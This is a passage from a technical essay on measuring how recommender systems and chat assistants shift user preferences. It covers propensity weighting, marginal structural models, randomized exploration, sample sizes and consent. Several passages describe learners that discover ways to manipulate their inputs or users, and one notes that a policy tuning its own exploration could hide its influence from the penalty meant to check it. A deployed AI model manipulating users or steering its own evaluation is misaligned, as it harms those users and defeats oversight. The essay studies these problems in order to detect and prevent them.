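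They use a small prediction problem to test for this. In each round, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is therefore zero, but a guess above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an average total squared error of 2 per round. If it always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first falls to zero, so its total error is lower.

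Ordinary training does not find the strategy of guessing above 0.5 to get easier numbers, because each update reduces the error on the current round's numbers, which pulls the guess back towards zero. Adding population-based training often led learners to adopt the strategy, even though the error measure was the same. This method runs several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 gets easier numbers, scores better, and is more likely to be copied.

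Krueger and colleagues then simulated news recommendation, designing the simulation so that recommendations could change users' interests and drive some users away. Recommenders trained with the population method changed interests earlier, faster and by more. They also changed the makeup of the user base more than ordinary recommenders with the same performance.

As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner among separate copies of the environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked on the small test problems but not in the news simulation.

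A company that tries several models on separate groups of users, and keeps the one with the best results after a few months, is doing something similar to population-based training. Suppose it judges each human-dynamics model by how well it predicts the users whom that model's policy has been influencing. The company will then tend to keep models whose policies made people more predictable, even though refitting doesn't itself reward this.

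### What carries over to a human-dynamics model

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Users | Could preferences change? | What learned from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Simulated | No | Recommender |
| Krauth and colleagues | Simulated, partly from film ratings | No | Recommender |
| Noordeh and colleagues | Simulated from film ratings | No | Recommender |
| Jiang and colleagues | Simulated | Yes, by a fixed rule | Click-rate estimates, in two of five methods |
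| Luo and colleagues | Real | Yes, but not measured separately | Recommender |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated by language models | Not between rounds | Chat assistant |
| OpenAI | Real | Yes, but no measurement reported | Chat assistant, with a new reward signal |
| Krueger and colleagues | Simulated | Yes, by a fixed rule | Recommender |

None of these systems retrained an explicit model of how preferences change, so the results can't show how long an error in such a model would last. They are more informative about the logs such a model would have to learn from. Retraining a recommender can make people's histories more alike, leaving fewer differences to use in estimating the effect of content. A feed can also keep leaving out something people would respond to, as appears to have happened on the video platform.

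A recommender has one advantage over a human-dynamics model, because its click predictions can be checked directly against the next log for everything it chose to show. Predictions of the natural preference shift can't be checked this way against the deployed policy's log.

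## Correcting the logs by reweighting and causal adjustment

A deployed policy's log contains some evidence about other policies if the deployed one occasionally treated similar people differently. When a feed shows cooking videos to a few viewers who would usually get true crime, their responses can be used to estimate how the other true crime viewers would have responded. Reweighting counts those few viewers more heavily in the next refit. It needs the fewest resources of any countermeasure because it uses logs the company already has.

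### Inverse-propensity weighting

The *propensity* of an action is the probability with which the policy chose it, given what the policy knew at the time. Suppose a feed has 10,000 viewers. Half have an interest in sensational clips that is already growing by 0.03 a week, and the other half's interest is flat. Seeing the clips adds 0.01 a week for anyone. The feed shows them to 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, with these results:

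| Viewers | Saw the clips | Didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Growing interest | 4,500 viewers, up 0.04 | 500 viewers, up 0.03 |
| Flat interest | 500 viewers, up 0.01 | 4,500 viewers, no change |

Interest rose by an average of 0.037 among viewers who saw the clips and 0.003 among the others, so the clips appear to add 0.034 a week, more than three times their true effect. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each viewer's contribution by the probability of what happened to that viewer, either seeing the clips or not seeing them. Each group of 4,500 then counts as 4,500/0.9 = 5,000 viewers, and each group of 500 counts as 500/0.1 = 5,000. The weighted averages are 0.025 for viewers who saw the clips and 0.015 for the others, and the difference is the correct 0.01.

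*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes such weights as creating a pseudopopulation in which someone with a weight of 10 appears ten times. In this pseudopopulation, growing interest no longer makes a viewer more likely to have seen the clips.

Estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced is called *off-policy evaluation*. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, give the standard estimator:

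estimated value = (1/n) Σ r · π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here x is what the policy knew, a is the action it took, r is the outcome, and n is the number of rows in the log. If π_new is the reference policy and r is the change in a person's preferences, the formula estimates the natural preference shift.

The estimator requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take in the same situation. Statisticians call this *common support* or *positivity*. This condition is hard to meet when the reference policy is random selection, because the old policy must then have had some chance of showing anything to anyone.

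Even when the condition holds, small propensities make the estimate noisy. The next table varies the chance of the less likely action for each viewer in the example, again assuming individual weekly changes have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Chance of the less likely action | Viewers who received it | Weight of each | Standard error of the clips' estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
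| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |

At 1%, the standard error is as large as the effect. Engineers often clip the weights, capping them at a maximum, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5 in the original example, the estimated effect is 0.02, twice the true value.

Errors in the propensities also bias the result. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares several estimates with the average return that the logging policy earned. It attributes a discrepancy in the stepwise weighted estimate to clipping and imperfect propensity estimates. A company can avoid having to estimate the propensities by recording each one when the policy acts.

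Researchers who use public datasets often have to guess what people saw. In *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) have no record of this, so they infer it from what people clicked, partly by assuming that a recommender tends to show similar items at the same time.

Reweighting can still make a large difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10, in which the logging policy shows the least valuable items most often. Without reweighting, a recommender trained on the log favours items according to their value multiplied by how often the logging policy showed them, so it settles on items that are moderately valuable and moderately common. With reweighting, it finds the best item, which the logging policy showed less than 2% of the time.

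### The adjustment for feedback loops

Krauth and colleagues adapt this weighting to recommenders that retrain repeatedly. They draw the loop as a causal graph with separate variables for each round. In round s, the recommendations Aₛ affect the ratings Rₛ. The system then estimates people's preferences from all recommendations and ratings so far, and this estimate, Θ̂ₛ, determines the next recommendations, Aₛ₊₁. People's true preferences, Θ, affect the ratings in every round.

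In this graph, earlier ratings influence later recommendations only through the system's own estimate. Adjusting for the estimate the system was using at the time is therefore enough to isolate the effect of a recommendation on a rating. The company computed that estimate, so it doesn't have to work out which facts about a person to adjust for. In training, the adjustment only multiplies each rating's term in the loss function by 1/P(Aₛ | Θ̂ₛ₋₁).

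This basic version requires that any item could go to any person in every round. Many recommenders never show the same item to someone twice, so an item's probability falls to zero once the person has seen it. Krauth and colleagues deal with this by letting a rating from one round stand in for the ratings that the same person would have given in others. If the system shows one item to one person per round, and there are N possible pairs of person and item, a rating from round s has the following weight by round t:

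W = N/(N−s) · [ (t−s) + (N−t)/(N−s+1) · 1/P ]

P is the probability that the system chose that pair. Suppose there are 100 pairs and 50 rounds have passed. A rating from round 10 has a weight of 100 if the system chose at random among the 91 remaining pairs. Its weight is 50 if the pair was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, and 600 if it was a tenth as likely.

Krauth and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 3,000 users and 1,000 items and measured the error on randomly chosen ratings. The mean squared error was 2.001 without correction, 1.896 with the best earlier correction they tested, and 1.818 with theirs, 9% lower than without correction. In their other two simulations, the corrected model also predicted better than the uncorrected one, but a model trained on ratings of random items usually predicted better than both.

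The 9% improvement came from a log in which every unseen item had a reasonable chance of being shown. After the first round, the simulated system was only ten times as likely to show a user one of that user's 100 top-ranked items as any other unseen item. A real feed that nearly always shows its top choices would produce much larger weights and noisier estimates.

The larger problem for a human-dynamics model is that this graph has no arrow from the recommendations to Θ, so true preferences stay fixed. The method for items shown only once depends on this, since its proof assumes that a person would respond to an item the same way in any round. The method therefore uses the rating a viewer gave a true-crime clip before months of watching true crime as the rating she would give it afterwards. A human-dynamics model has to learn the difference between those two ratings.

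Krauth and colleagues suggest that their method could handle changing preferences if the model of people took the date as an input. Such a model could represent a viewer's growing taste for true crime, but not what her taste would be now if the feed had shown her something else.

### When earlier exposure changes later exposure

If the feed changes viewers' interests, and those interests affect what it shows next, a correction has to work through the sequence one step at a time. Suppose a feed shows sensational clips to a random half of 2,000 viewers in week one. Afterwards, 80% of those who saw the clips have high interest in them, compared with 20% of the others. In week two, the feed shows the clips to 90% of viewers with high interest and 10% of those with low interest. A viewer's final preference score is 0.2, plus 0.3 if interest was high after week one, plus 0.1 if the viewer saw the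 clips in week two.

If everyone saw the clips in both weeks, the average score would be 0.54. If nobody saw them in either week, it would be 0.26. The true effect of two weeks of clips is therefore 0.28. An analyst with the log could estimate it by comparing viewers who saw the clips in both weeks with those who saw them in neither:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.38 |
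| Comparing only viewers with the same interest after week one | 0.10 |
| Weighting by the propensities of both weeks | 0.28 |

Without adjustment, the estimate is too high because in week two the feed showed the clips mostly to people whose interest was already high. Comparing people with equal interest removes that bias, but it also removes the first week's effect, which came from raising interest. A manipulation penalty that used the adjusted estimate of 0.10 would miss most of the influence it was meant to measure.

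Robins and colleagues met the same problem in medicine. Doctors treating HIV used a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, to decide whether to prescribe the drug AZT, and AZT in turn affected the count. An analyst has to adjust for the count because it influences later treatment, but including it in an ordinary regression biases the estimate because earlier treatment has altered it. Their solution, the *marginal structural model*, is a model of the average outcome under each possible sequence of treatments. The analyst fits it with weights that multiply over time:

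w = 1/P(a₀ | h₀) × 1/P(a₁ | h₁) × … × 1/P(a_K | h_K)

Here aₖ is the action at step k, and hₖ is everything recorded before it that influenced the choice, including earlier actions. In the two-week example, a viewer who saw the clips, still had low interest, and then saw them again has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. There are 20 such viewers, so together they represent 400 viewers.

Robins and colleagues recommend *stabilized weights*, which replace each 1 in the numerators with the probability of the action given only the earlier actions. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) writes the result for two periods as

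P(a₀)/P(a₀ | L₀) × P(a₁ | a₀)/P(a₁ | a₀, L₀, L₁)

where L is the recorded state of the person. The weight of 20 becomes 7.4, since 74% of those who saw the clips in week one saw them again. Stabilizing doesn't make the estimates more precise if the analyst estimates every sequence separately. It usually helps when the analyst assumes a simpler pattern, for instance that each week of clips adds the same amount.

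Companies have an advantage over medical researchers, who must assume that they have recorded everything that influenced both treatment and outcome and can't test this assumption with their data. A company can log what its policy knew and the probability of each choice, which is all it needs to calculate the weights, even if it doesn't know the person's true preferences. But people also search for videos and follow links from friends, and the logged probabilities don't cover those choices. The company would still have to infer the outcome, a change in preferences, from behaviour.

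Some viewers leave before the outcome can be measured. Robins and colleagues treat leaving as another event in the sequence and multiply each viewer's weight by a second weight, based on that viewer's probability of staying. The company has to estimate this probability, and the correction works only if the log records the relevant reasons for leaving.

A team could use a marginal structural model to check its human-dynamics model by comparing the average natural preference shift that the human-dynamics model predicts with the weighted estimate from the log, both overall and for groups of people defined by their characteristics at the start. The marginal structural model can't replace the human-dynamics model, because it can't represent how an action's effect depends on something that changes over time, such as a person's current taste.

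### How quickly long sequences use up the data

Because the weights multiply, precision falls quickly as sequences get longer. Suppose a feed has a 90% chance of showing a viewer sensational clips each week, and the reference policy would have a 50% chance. Each week multiplies a viewer's weight by 0.5/0.9 if the viewer saw the clips and by 0.5/0.1 if not. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. For 10,000 viewers, the usual approximation gives about 3,600 after one week, 60 after five, and less than one after ten.

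*Estimation of time-varying treatment effects using marginal structural models* (Seya, Taguri and Ishii, 2024) reduces this problem by weighting only the part of the treatment history that the outcome depends on, and offers tests for how far back to go. If only the last three weeks mattered in this example, the effective sample size would stay at about 470 however long the log was. But an analyst who ignores earlier weeks can't detect slow changes in preference, and tests on a log with few informative long sequences may fail to show that those weeks matter.

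A new policy that differs greatly from the old one causes similar problems even over a single step. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), which uses students' records to learn teaching policies, reports that the effective sample size then drops and estimators give conflicting results. The method optimizes immediate rewards instead of long-term learning. Planning over sequences would take substantially more data and computation, according to the paper.

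### Off-policy evaluation when users change

Research on changing environments has mostly dealt with changes that would happen whatever the policy did. Shimizu and colleagues use older logs to estimate how a policy will perform in the future. They give extra weight to data from times that resemble the target, such as the same season or day of the week, and use a fitted model for whatever those patterns don't explain. This would help a feed prepare for seasonal changes such as Christmas. But in their formulation, the outcome depends on the time, the person's recorded characteristics and the current action. It doesn't separately model how earlier actions changed the person.

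Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, allow past actions to cause changes in the environment. In their introductory example, a robot earns 10 for running to a task and 8 for walking, but running wears out its motors and lowers all future rewards. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will choose running every day and make the damage worse.

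Their method splits the log into periods and uses the same importance ratios, π_new/π_old, twice. It first estimates how the new policy would have performed in each past period. It then estimates how that performance would have changed from one period to the next if the new policy had been running, since the old policy caused some of the changes in the log. Finally, it projects the trend forward. On simulated robots, cars, diabetes patients and air ambulances, it generally predicted future performance better than methods that ignored change or assumed the policy didn't affect it. When conditions changed quickly, its estimates could still be very noisy.

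The method assumes that a policy's current performance is enough to predict how its performance will change under whichever policy runs next. This is doubtful for preferences. A feed might earn the same engagement from people who love cooking videos and from people it has drawn into true crime, and a new policy could affect the two groups very differently. None of the test problems involved preferences.

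Huang and colleagues note that earlier recommendations may influence later choices, and they let the propensities vary over time. However, they aim to predict what people would choose if every item were equally likely to appear, not how people's tastes would develop under that policy.

Live systems also tend to optimize for rewards over short periods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a deployed recommender that used off-policy correction with a reward horizon of 4 to 10 hours, and the published comparison with ordinary recommendations lasted five days. Both periods are too short to show a gradual change in what people want.

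### Actions the policy never took

Reweighting can count a rare case many times, but it can't supply a case the log doesn't contain. Robins and colleagues warn against using marginal structural models in studies where everyone in some group is certain to receive the same treatment. Their example is workers who are off the job and so can't be exposed to a chemical in the factory.

The estimators still return a number when this happens. In the earlier case, a policy pushes sensational content to all 10,000 viewers every week. Their preference score would rise by 0.03 a week under a reference policy that pushed it half the time. The standard estimator gives every row a weight of 0.5 and returns 0.025. If the team divides by the total weight instead of the number of rows, as is common, it gets 0.05.

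A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors on the logged actions. The company's model makes no errors on those actions, so the estimator returns the model's prediction of 0.045. A team can detect the problem by checking whether the weights average about 1, which they don't here, but this check doesn't estimate the missing effect.

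A long sequence of actions can be missing from the logs even if each action has a reasonable chance of being taken. If a feed leaves out sensational clips in 10% of weeks, independently each week, the chance that a given viewer goes ten weeks without them is one in ten billion. To learn what people would be like after such a break, a company has to deliberately withhold the clips from some of them for that long. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats choosing a policy that produces useful logs as a separate problem, because the policy affects real users while it collects the data.

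## Randomizing what people are shown

If everyone in a log was shown sensational clips, the company can run an experiment to collect the missing data. It picks some viewers at random, leaves the clips out of their feeds, and compares the changes in their preferences with the changes in everyone else's. Researchers call an action *exploration* when a system takes it to learn something rather than to get the best immediate result.

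### How chance separates drift from influence

The 10,000 viewers' preference for sensational content rises by 0.05 a week. The clips cause 0.04 of this and the viewers' own drift causes 0.01, but the company's model attributes 0.01 to the clips and 0.04 to drift. Suppose the feed withholds the clips for a week from 5% of the viewers, chosen by a random-number generator. The choice doesn't depend on viewers' tastes, history or friends, so both groups have the same average drift, apart from chance. Scores rise by about 0.05 among viewers who still see the clips and by about 0.01 among the others. The difference of 0.04 is the clips' effect, which is twice what the penalty permits. The test also shows that the company's model is wrong, because it had predicted a rise of 0.04 without the clips.

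Reweighting uses cases of this kind that arose by accident in an old log, and it requires the probability of each one. In an experiment, the company sets the probabilities itself, so it knows them exactly and can keep them from becoming too small.

Refitting the model on the new log would correct it, and the next policy would show the clips to no one. The company could then keep its estimate of their effect current only by showing them to some viewers at random, even though its own model now predicts that they manipulate people. Withholding such content is easier to justify than showing it, so the best time to run the experiment is while the policy still shows the clips.

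### What to randomize

The penalty depends on the natural preference shift, and the most direct way to measure that shift is to assign some people to the reference policy. Withholding one kind of content answers a narrower question but changes people's feeds much less.

A company can test 20 kinds of content at once by withholding each kind from an independently drawn random 5% of viewers, rather than dividing viewers into 20 groups. About 36% of viewers then miss nothing, most of the rest miss one or two kinds, and every viewer counts in all 20 comparisons. This works if the effects of different kinds of content roughly add up.

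The experiment measures the clips' effect relative to whatever fills their slots. If the feed replaces sensational clips with slightly milder ones, the difference between the groups will understate the clips' influence.

Where the randomness enters the system also matters. Most large feeds first collect candidate items and then rank them. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested adding random items to the candidates for the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The ranker still appears to have decided which of those items reached the screen. In such a design, what a person sees depends partly on the model's predictions about that person, and randomization should remove that dependence.

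A "random feed" may still favor some content over the rest. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalized feeds of two million people on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform represents each person's tastes as a list of numbers, and it replaced these users' lists with random ones drawn from around the average user's list. The new feeds ignored personal history but still leaned towards the average user's tastes, which the old algorithm may have helped to form. A company that used such a feed as its reference policy would get a different natural preference shift than if it used a feed that picked evenly from all content.

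Engineers can also add noise to the policy's scores, so that it sometimes shows items it would otherwise have ranked lower. Jiang and colleagues tested this on their simulated recommender, which otherwise always shows a person's five favourite items. They added a random number between −ε and ε to each score and varied ε from 0 to 10, over 20,000 steps. A little noise made interests drift faster than no noise did, but the drift slowed as they added more.

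Without noise, the recommender tends to keep showing the items the person liked best at the start, which aren't necessarily the ones whose appeal grows fastest with exposure. A little noise makes it occasionally show other items. If interest in one of these grows quickly, the item soon ranks among the top five without the noise, and the recommender keeps showing it. With more noise, the recommender shows so many different items that interest in each grows more slowly.

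That recommender had no manipulation penalty, so it fully exploited whatever the noise revealed. A company can lower this risk by using the randomized data to fit the human-dynamics model and keeping that data out of the system that personalizes the feed.

Randomly chosen replies from a chat assistant would be useless and sometimes dangerous. A developer could instead randomize one habit, such as ending replies with a question, while the assistant otherwise answers normally. The ordinary randomness in how language models pick words is a poor substitute because it mostly changes phrasing and may leave the habit the same every time.

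### For whom, and how many

So far the weekly changes in the example have had a standard deviation of 0.1. Real people may vary more, so suppose it is 0.2. The table shows what the company could learn in one week by withholding the clips from different shares of its 10,000 viewers. The intervals assume that the estimate equals the true effect of 0.04. In practice it will be somewhat higher or lower, which the last column accounts for.

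| Share withheld | Viewers withheld | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that the whole interval lies above the limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.079 | 17% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.009 | 0.022 to 0.058 | 59% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.027 to 0.053 | 85% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.032 to 0.048 | Over 99% |

With 1% randomized, the result is inconclusive because it is compatible with anything from almost no influence to nearly four times the permitted amount. With 5% randomized, the typical interval only just excludes the limit, and the test has a 59% chance of giving a clear result. Repeating the test on a new 5% the following week would raise that chance to 87%, if changes in the two weeks are independent.

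Precision depends mainly on the number of people in the smaller group, not on its share of the total. A platform with 100 million viewers could get the same standard error of 0.009 by withholding the clips from about 500 of them.

Those 500 people are enough to estimate only the average effect. If 2% of viewers are especially susceptible, a random 5% of 10,000 viewers will include about ten of them. The standard error for this group is about 0.065, which is larger than the effect itself. Estimating the effect on them as precisely as the overall average would take about 500,000 viewers, or a much higher withholding rate within the group. The higher rate would require the company to know in advance who is susceptible.

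An experiment can also exclude some people. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022) tested a new recommender in a randomized trial but included only users who had already interacted with at least sixty stories, because the method requires a long history. A human-dynamics model fitted to data from such a trial would have no randomized evidence about newcomers, whose initial preferences matter most for a penalty.

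People can also look for what the feed leaves out. In Kalra's experiment, users with a strong interest in toxic posts sought out ones the feed no longer showed them. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on Spotify, found that personalized recommendations changed what people searched for on their own. So the log has to cover searches and shared links as well as the feed.

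Suppose viewers in the withheld group find 30% of their usual clips by searching. The measured difference then falls from 0.04 to 0.028. With 5% withheld, the interval runs from 0.010 to 0.046, which includes the limit. 0.028 is arguably the right figure for the penalty, because it is the difference the feed makes when people are free to search. But if the human-dynamics model has to predict the effect of seeing a clip, the team must use the record of what each person actually saw.

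### For how long

A company could withhold the clips from a newly drawn 5% of viewers every week or from the same 5% for the whole experiment. Weekly draws are enough to measure an immediate effect, and they spread the inconvenience over more people, but they produce almost no long sequences of weeks without the clips. About 25 of the 10,000 viewers would go without the clips in both of any two given weeks, and about one would in all of any three. The probability that a viewer goes without for ten weeks in a row is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the company instead assigns the same 5% for all ten weeks, it gets 500 complete sequences, less any viewers who leave.

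A short test can't replace these, even if it's very precise. Suppose a viewer's taste for the clips drops to 80% of its starting level after one week without them. If it keeps falling at that rate, 11% will be left after ten weeks. But the taste might have two equal parts, one that fades by 40% a week and one that doesn't fade. That also leaves 80% after one week, but 50% after ten. The two possibilities imply very different natural preference shifts, and a one-week test can't distinguish them however many people take part.

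The educational trial assigned each user to a single condition for a related reason. Most people in its past data had seen only a few of the stories the new system would have recommended, so the data couldn't show the effect of sustained exposure.

Keeping people on a random feed for a long time isn't sufficient either, as Kalra's experiment shows. The platform kept the same 1% of its users on the random feed from February to December 2023. The experiment was partly meant to estimate how much seeing toxic posts leads people to share them. But over many random draws, these users all received about the same proportion of toxic posts, which left too little variation to estimate this from the experiment alone. They each saw roughly 14 toxic posts out of about 210 in a month. If each post were an independent draw, the toxic share would typically differ between people by about 1.7 percentage points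 over one month and by only about 0.5 over ten.

Kalra therefore estimated the response with a model that assumes people's preferences are fixed, and found that 1% less exposure to toxic posts reduced sharing by 0.16%. A team studying preference change can't assume this. It could instead randomize the proportion of a kind of content that each person sees, so that for months some people get none, others a little and others the usual amount.

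People also drop out of long experiments. On the random feed, those most interested in toxic content were more likely to leave. If their tastes would also have changed the most, comparing only the people who stayed would give misleading results. Kalra calculated how far the departures could have altered the results and found a narrow range, but a company would have to repeat this check for each outcome it cares about.

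### What exploration has cost and revealed

Kalra reports that in the first month the random feed cut the average user's time on the platform by 35% and the number of posts viewed by 14%. Views of toxic posts fell by 27%. If another company saw the same effect, showing a random feed to 5% of its users would reduce total time on its platform by 1.75%.

Smaller amounts of randomization reduce engagement much less. With the random additions to Taobao's candidates, total video views fell by 0.17% and the number of newly encountered categories rose by 0.12%, but neither change was statistically significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that random exploration risks lowering engagement and has no measurable benefit.

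That conclusion concerns what people watched during the test, not how much a model could have learned from the data. The same paper has evidence that there was something to learn. The ranker's click predictions were 4% too high for familiar kinds of content, 15% too high for categories the person hadn't seen recently, and 24% too high for content from those categories that the platform had boosted. The ranker was least accurate about the content it had shown least, and the platform could measure these errors only because it had shown some of that content.

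Fan and colleagues preferred to bring back videos that the ranker had scored highly but never shown. This raised the number of newly encountered categories by 3.47%, with no significant change in total views. It is a sensible way to run a feed but a weak test of the model, because the model's own scores determine which cases the company sees. If the ranker wrongly gives a video a low score, the method is unlikely to reveal the error.

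Ordinary experiments can hide the benefits of exploration for another reason. Su, Wang and colleagues explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) that platforms usually train one model on data from both the exploring group and the control group. Both groups then get any benefit from the exploration data, while only the exploring group bears the downsides. Exploration traffic is also typically 1% to 5% of the total, which is often too little to change what the model learns.

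They therefore kept the two groups' data apart on a short-video platform with billions of users. They trained one model on each group's log and tested both models within the same ordinary recommender, so that only the training data differed. With 5% of the data separated, the model trained on exploration data had less uncertainty. Its users were also more satisfied, and this gain kept growing over three months.

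This is good evidence that exploration can improve a recommender over time, but it only partly applies to a human-dynamics model. Su and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much five versions of a model disagreed, and versions that share an error will agree. In the viewers' example, five models trained from scratch with the same small penalty on large parameters would all estimate the clips' influence at 0.025. Higher satisfaction also doesn't rule out that the feed made people easier to satisfy.

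### A guarantee for repeated refitting

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that exploration in every round can make repeated refitting reliable, even if no available model is exactly right. Each round, half of the new data come from running the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration. The learner refits the model to all the data so far, optimizes a new policy against it, and repeats. The best policy found in this way, π̂, satisfies

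J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_opt + c · H · (ε_model + ε_regret)

J is a policy's expected total cost, so lower is better, and π′ is any comparison policy. ε_opt is how far the learner falls short when optimizing against the models. ε_model is the average error of the best available model on the combined data. ε_regret is how much worse the learner's models do than that best model, and it shrinks to zero over the rounds. H converts prediction errors into costs and equals γC/(1−γ)², where C is the range of possible costs at each step and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

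The number c measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often π′ would produce them to how often the exploration does. If π′ is the reference policy and the exploration data come from people who stay on that policy, c is 1. If π′ withholds the clips for ten weeks, people's responses depend on all ten weeks, and the exploration withholds the clips in a random 5% of weeks, c is about 10 trillion. If the exploration never withholds them, c is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

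Even a moderate c weakens the result. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 90 and the total cost can't exceed 10. For a model error of 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.9 when c is 1, but when c is 20 it allows 18, which is more than the largest possible total.

The even split between exploration and policy data matters when no model can fit both. Ross and Bagnell warn that if exploration data are only a small part of the total, the model that fits best overall may do badly on them and slightly better on everything else. A company that can explore with only 5% of its users could weight the data from those users 19 times as heavily to restore the even split, but the fit would be noisier.

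Ross and Bagnell tested their method on a simulated helicopter. An earlier method used data from an expert controller, a program computed from the simulator's true dynamics, in the first round and only data from its own policies after that. Its policies improved for a while and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of exploration in later rounds. Their method eventually performed well with each of three sources of exploration data. For a company that regularly refits its model, this is a reason to keep exploring after the first release.

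The theorem implies that if the policies are bad despite good optimization and coverage, no available model fits the combined data well. The team can detect this failure from the fitting error. When a model is trained only on data from its own policy, the fitting error does not reveal the failure.

People don't meet all of the theorem's conditions, though. The theorem assumes that the system responds the same way in every round and that each run can start from the same distribution, but a company can't return its users to their original preferences. It also assumes that the cost function is known. A manipulation penalty calculates part of that function from the human-dynamics model's estimate of what people would have wanted, so an error in the model affects the objective as well as the predictions.

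### Harm, consent and control

Random exposure influences people too. In Kalra's experiment, users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 13 in a month on the random feed, compared with 10 on the personalized one. The average across all users fell because heavy viewers of toxic posts saw far fewer. A company that reported only the average would miss that its experiment had shown more toxic posts to the least exposed users.

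Small amounts of exposure can also have lasting effects if the recommender learns from them. In the experiment with celebrity sleep reminders, Luo and colleagues report that the platform switched off the boost once a user had received one reminder. Each person therefore got at most one boosted video in a week, while a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. Use of the app still stayed higher for weeks. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender's learning caused this. If so, a company could limit such effects by not letting the live recommender learn from randomized items.

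The defence of random exposure is that the deployed policy already influences everyone in whatever direction its objective rewards. A test on 500 people may reveal an influence that would otherwise continue to affect another 9,500. This argument is persuasive when the test withholds content, but much less so when it gives people something the company suspects is bad for them, because the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

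Consent is harder to settle, because the users in Kalra's experiment had agreed to such tests only through the platform's terms of service and didn't know they were taking part. Kalra points out that this has a scientific advantage, since people who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't, and people who know about an experiment may change their behaviour. But a test of whether a system manipulates people without their knowledge shouldn't itself be run without their knowledge. A company could tell all its users that it randomizes part of some feeds and let them opt out before random assignment. The comparison would still be fair among those who stayed in, though the results might not apply to those who opted out.

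Some content, such as material encouraging self-harm, is too harmful to show to randomly chosen people to measure its effect. The human-dynamics model will therefore have no randomized evidence about this material, and its predictions about it will rest on assumptions. The team can record this gap and ban the material with a fixed rule, so that blocking it doesn't depend on the penalty being accurate. Milder material that resembles it is harder to handle, because the policy may still show it and evidence from safer content may not apply.

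Companies often use a model to choose where to explore. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system at Google that predicts how easily each new item will find an audience and uses the prediction to divide a limited exploration budget. This helps new items get noticed with fewer wasted showings. But an algorithm that explores to increase engagement isn't designed to detect its own influence on people. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, such algorithms still narrowed what people saw and wanted.

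A policy that controls its own exploration could also avoid the cases that would count against it. If engineers tune the exploration rule over several refits and keep whichever version gives the best penalized score, they will tend to favour rules that never reveal an influence the model has missed. To prevent this, someone other than the team optimizing the policy can fix the probabilities in advance, make the random draw outside the policy, and keep the record of who was assigned to what.

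The policy can affect the experiment even when the draw is independent. If a viewer stops watching sensational clips, the policy may show her more celebrity gossip to keep her attention, and the experiment will then measure the effect of replacing sensational clips with gossip. The company can prevent this by fixing the rule for choosing replacements before the experiment starts.

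## Keeping data the deployed policy did not shape

A team usually tests a refitted model on a random tenth or fifth of the log, held out from training. This can show that the model has memorized its training data, but it doesn't reveal a *blind spot*, an effect on people that the model gets wrong and that its logs don't show, because the held-out rows come from the same policy as the rest and have the same gaps. The test also favours the deployed recommender, since, as Chaney and colleagues point out, recommenders score better on data shaped by a recommender like them.

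Carroll and colleagues first tested their model on trajectories from the same policies as its training data. They then compared its predictions for random slates with what the simulated people did under random slates. To make that second comparison, a company needs a *held-out log*, meaning data from people or periods that the deployed policy did not shape. There are three main ways to get one:

| Source | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
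|---|---|---|
| Log frozen before deployment | How people then responded to a wider range of content | How people respond now, or to new kinds of content |
| Standing cohort on a reference policy | The natural preference shift, as it happens | How the platform would develop without the deployed policy |
| Newcomers, recorded before their first exposure | Initial preferences | Any change over time |

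### Frozen logs

Suppose near-random selection produced half of a company's first log, and the company pools that log with nine later ones of the same size that contain no near-random data. Near-random data then make up 5% of the total. The number of near-random rows hasn't fallen, so a model flexible enough to fit every region of the data loses little accuracy. A model too simple for that will fit the majority better, as Ross and Bagnell warned.

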